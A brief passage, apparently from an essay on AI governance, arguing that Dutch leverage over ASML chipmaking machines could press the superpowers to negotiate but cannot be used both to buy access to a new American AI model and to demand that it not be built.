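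Supply-chain leverage could help persuade the superpowers to negotiate, since neither can easily replace ASML's machines. But a government can't easily use the same leverage for two purposes. If the Netherlands had promised a steady supply of machines in exchange for access to the next American model, it would be in a poor position to demand that nobody build that model.
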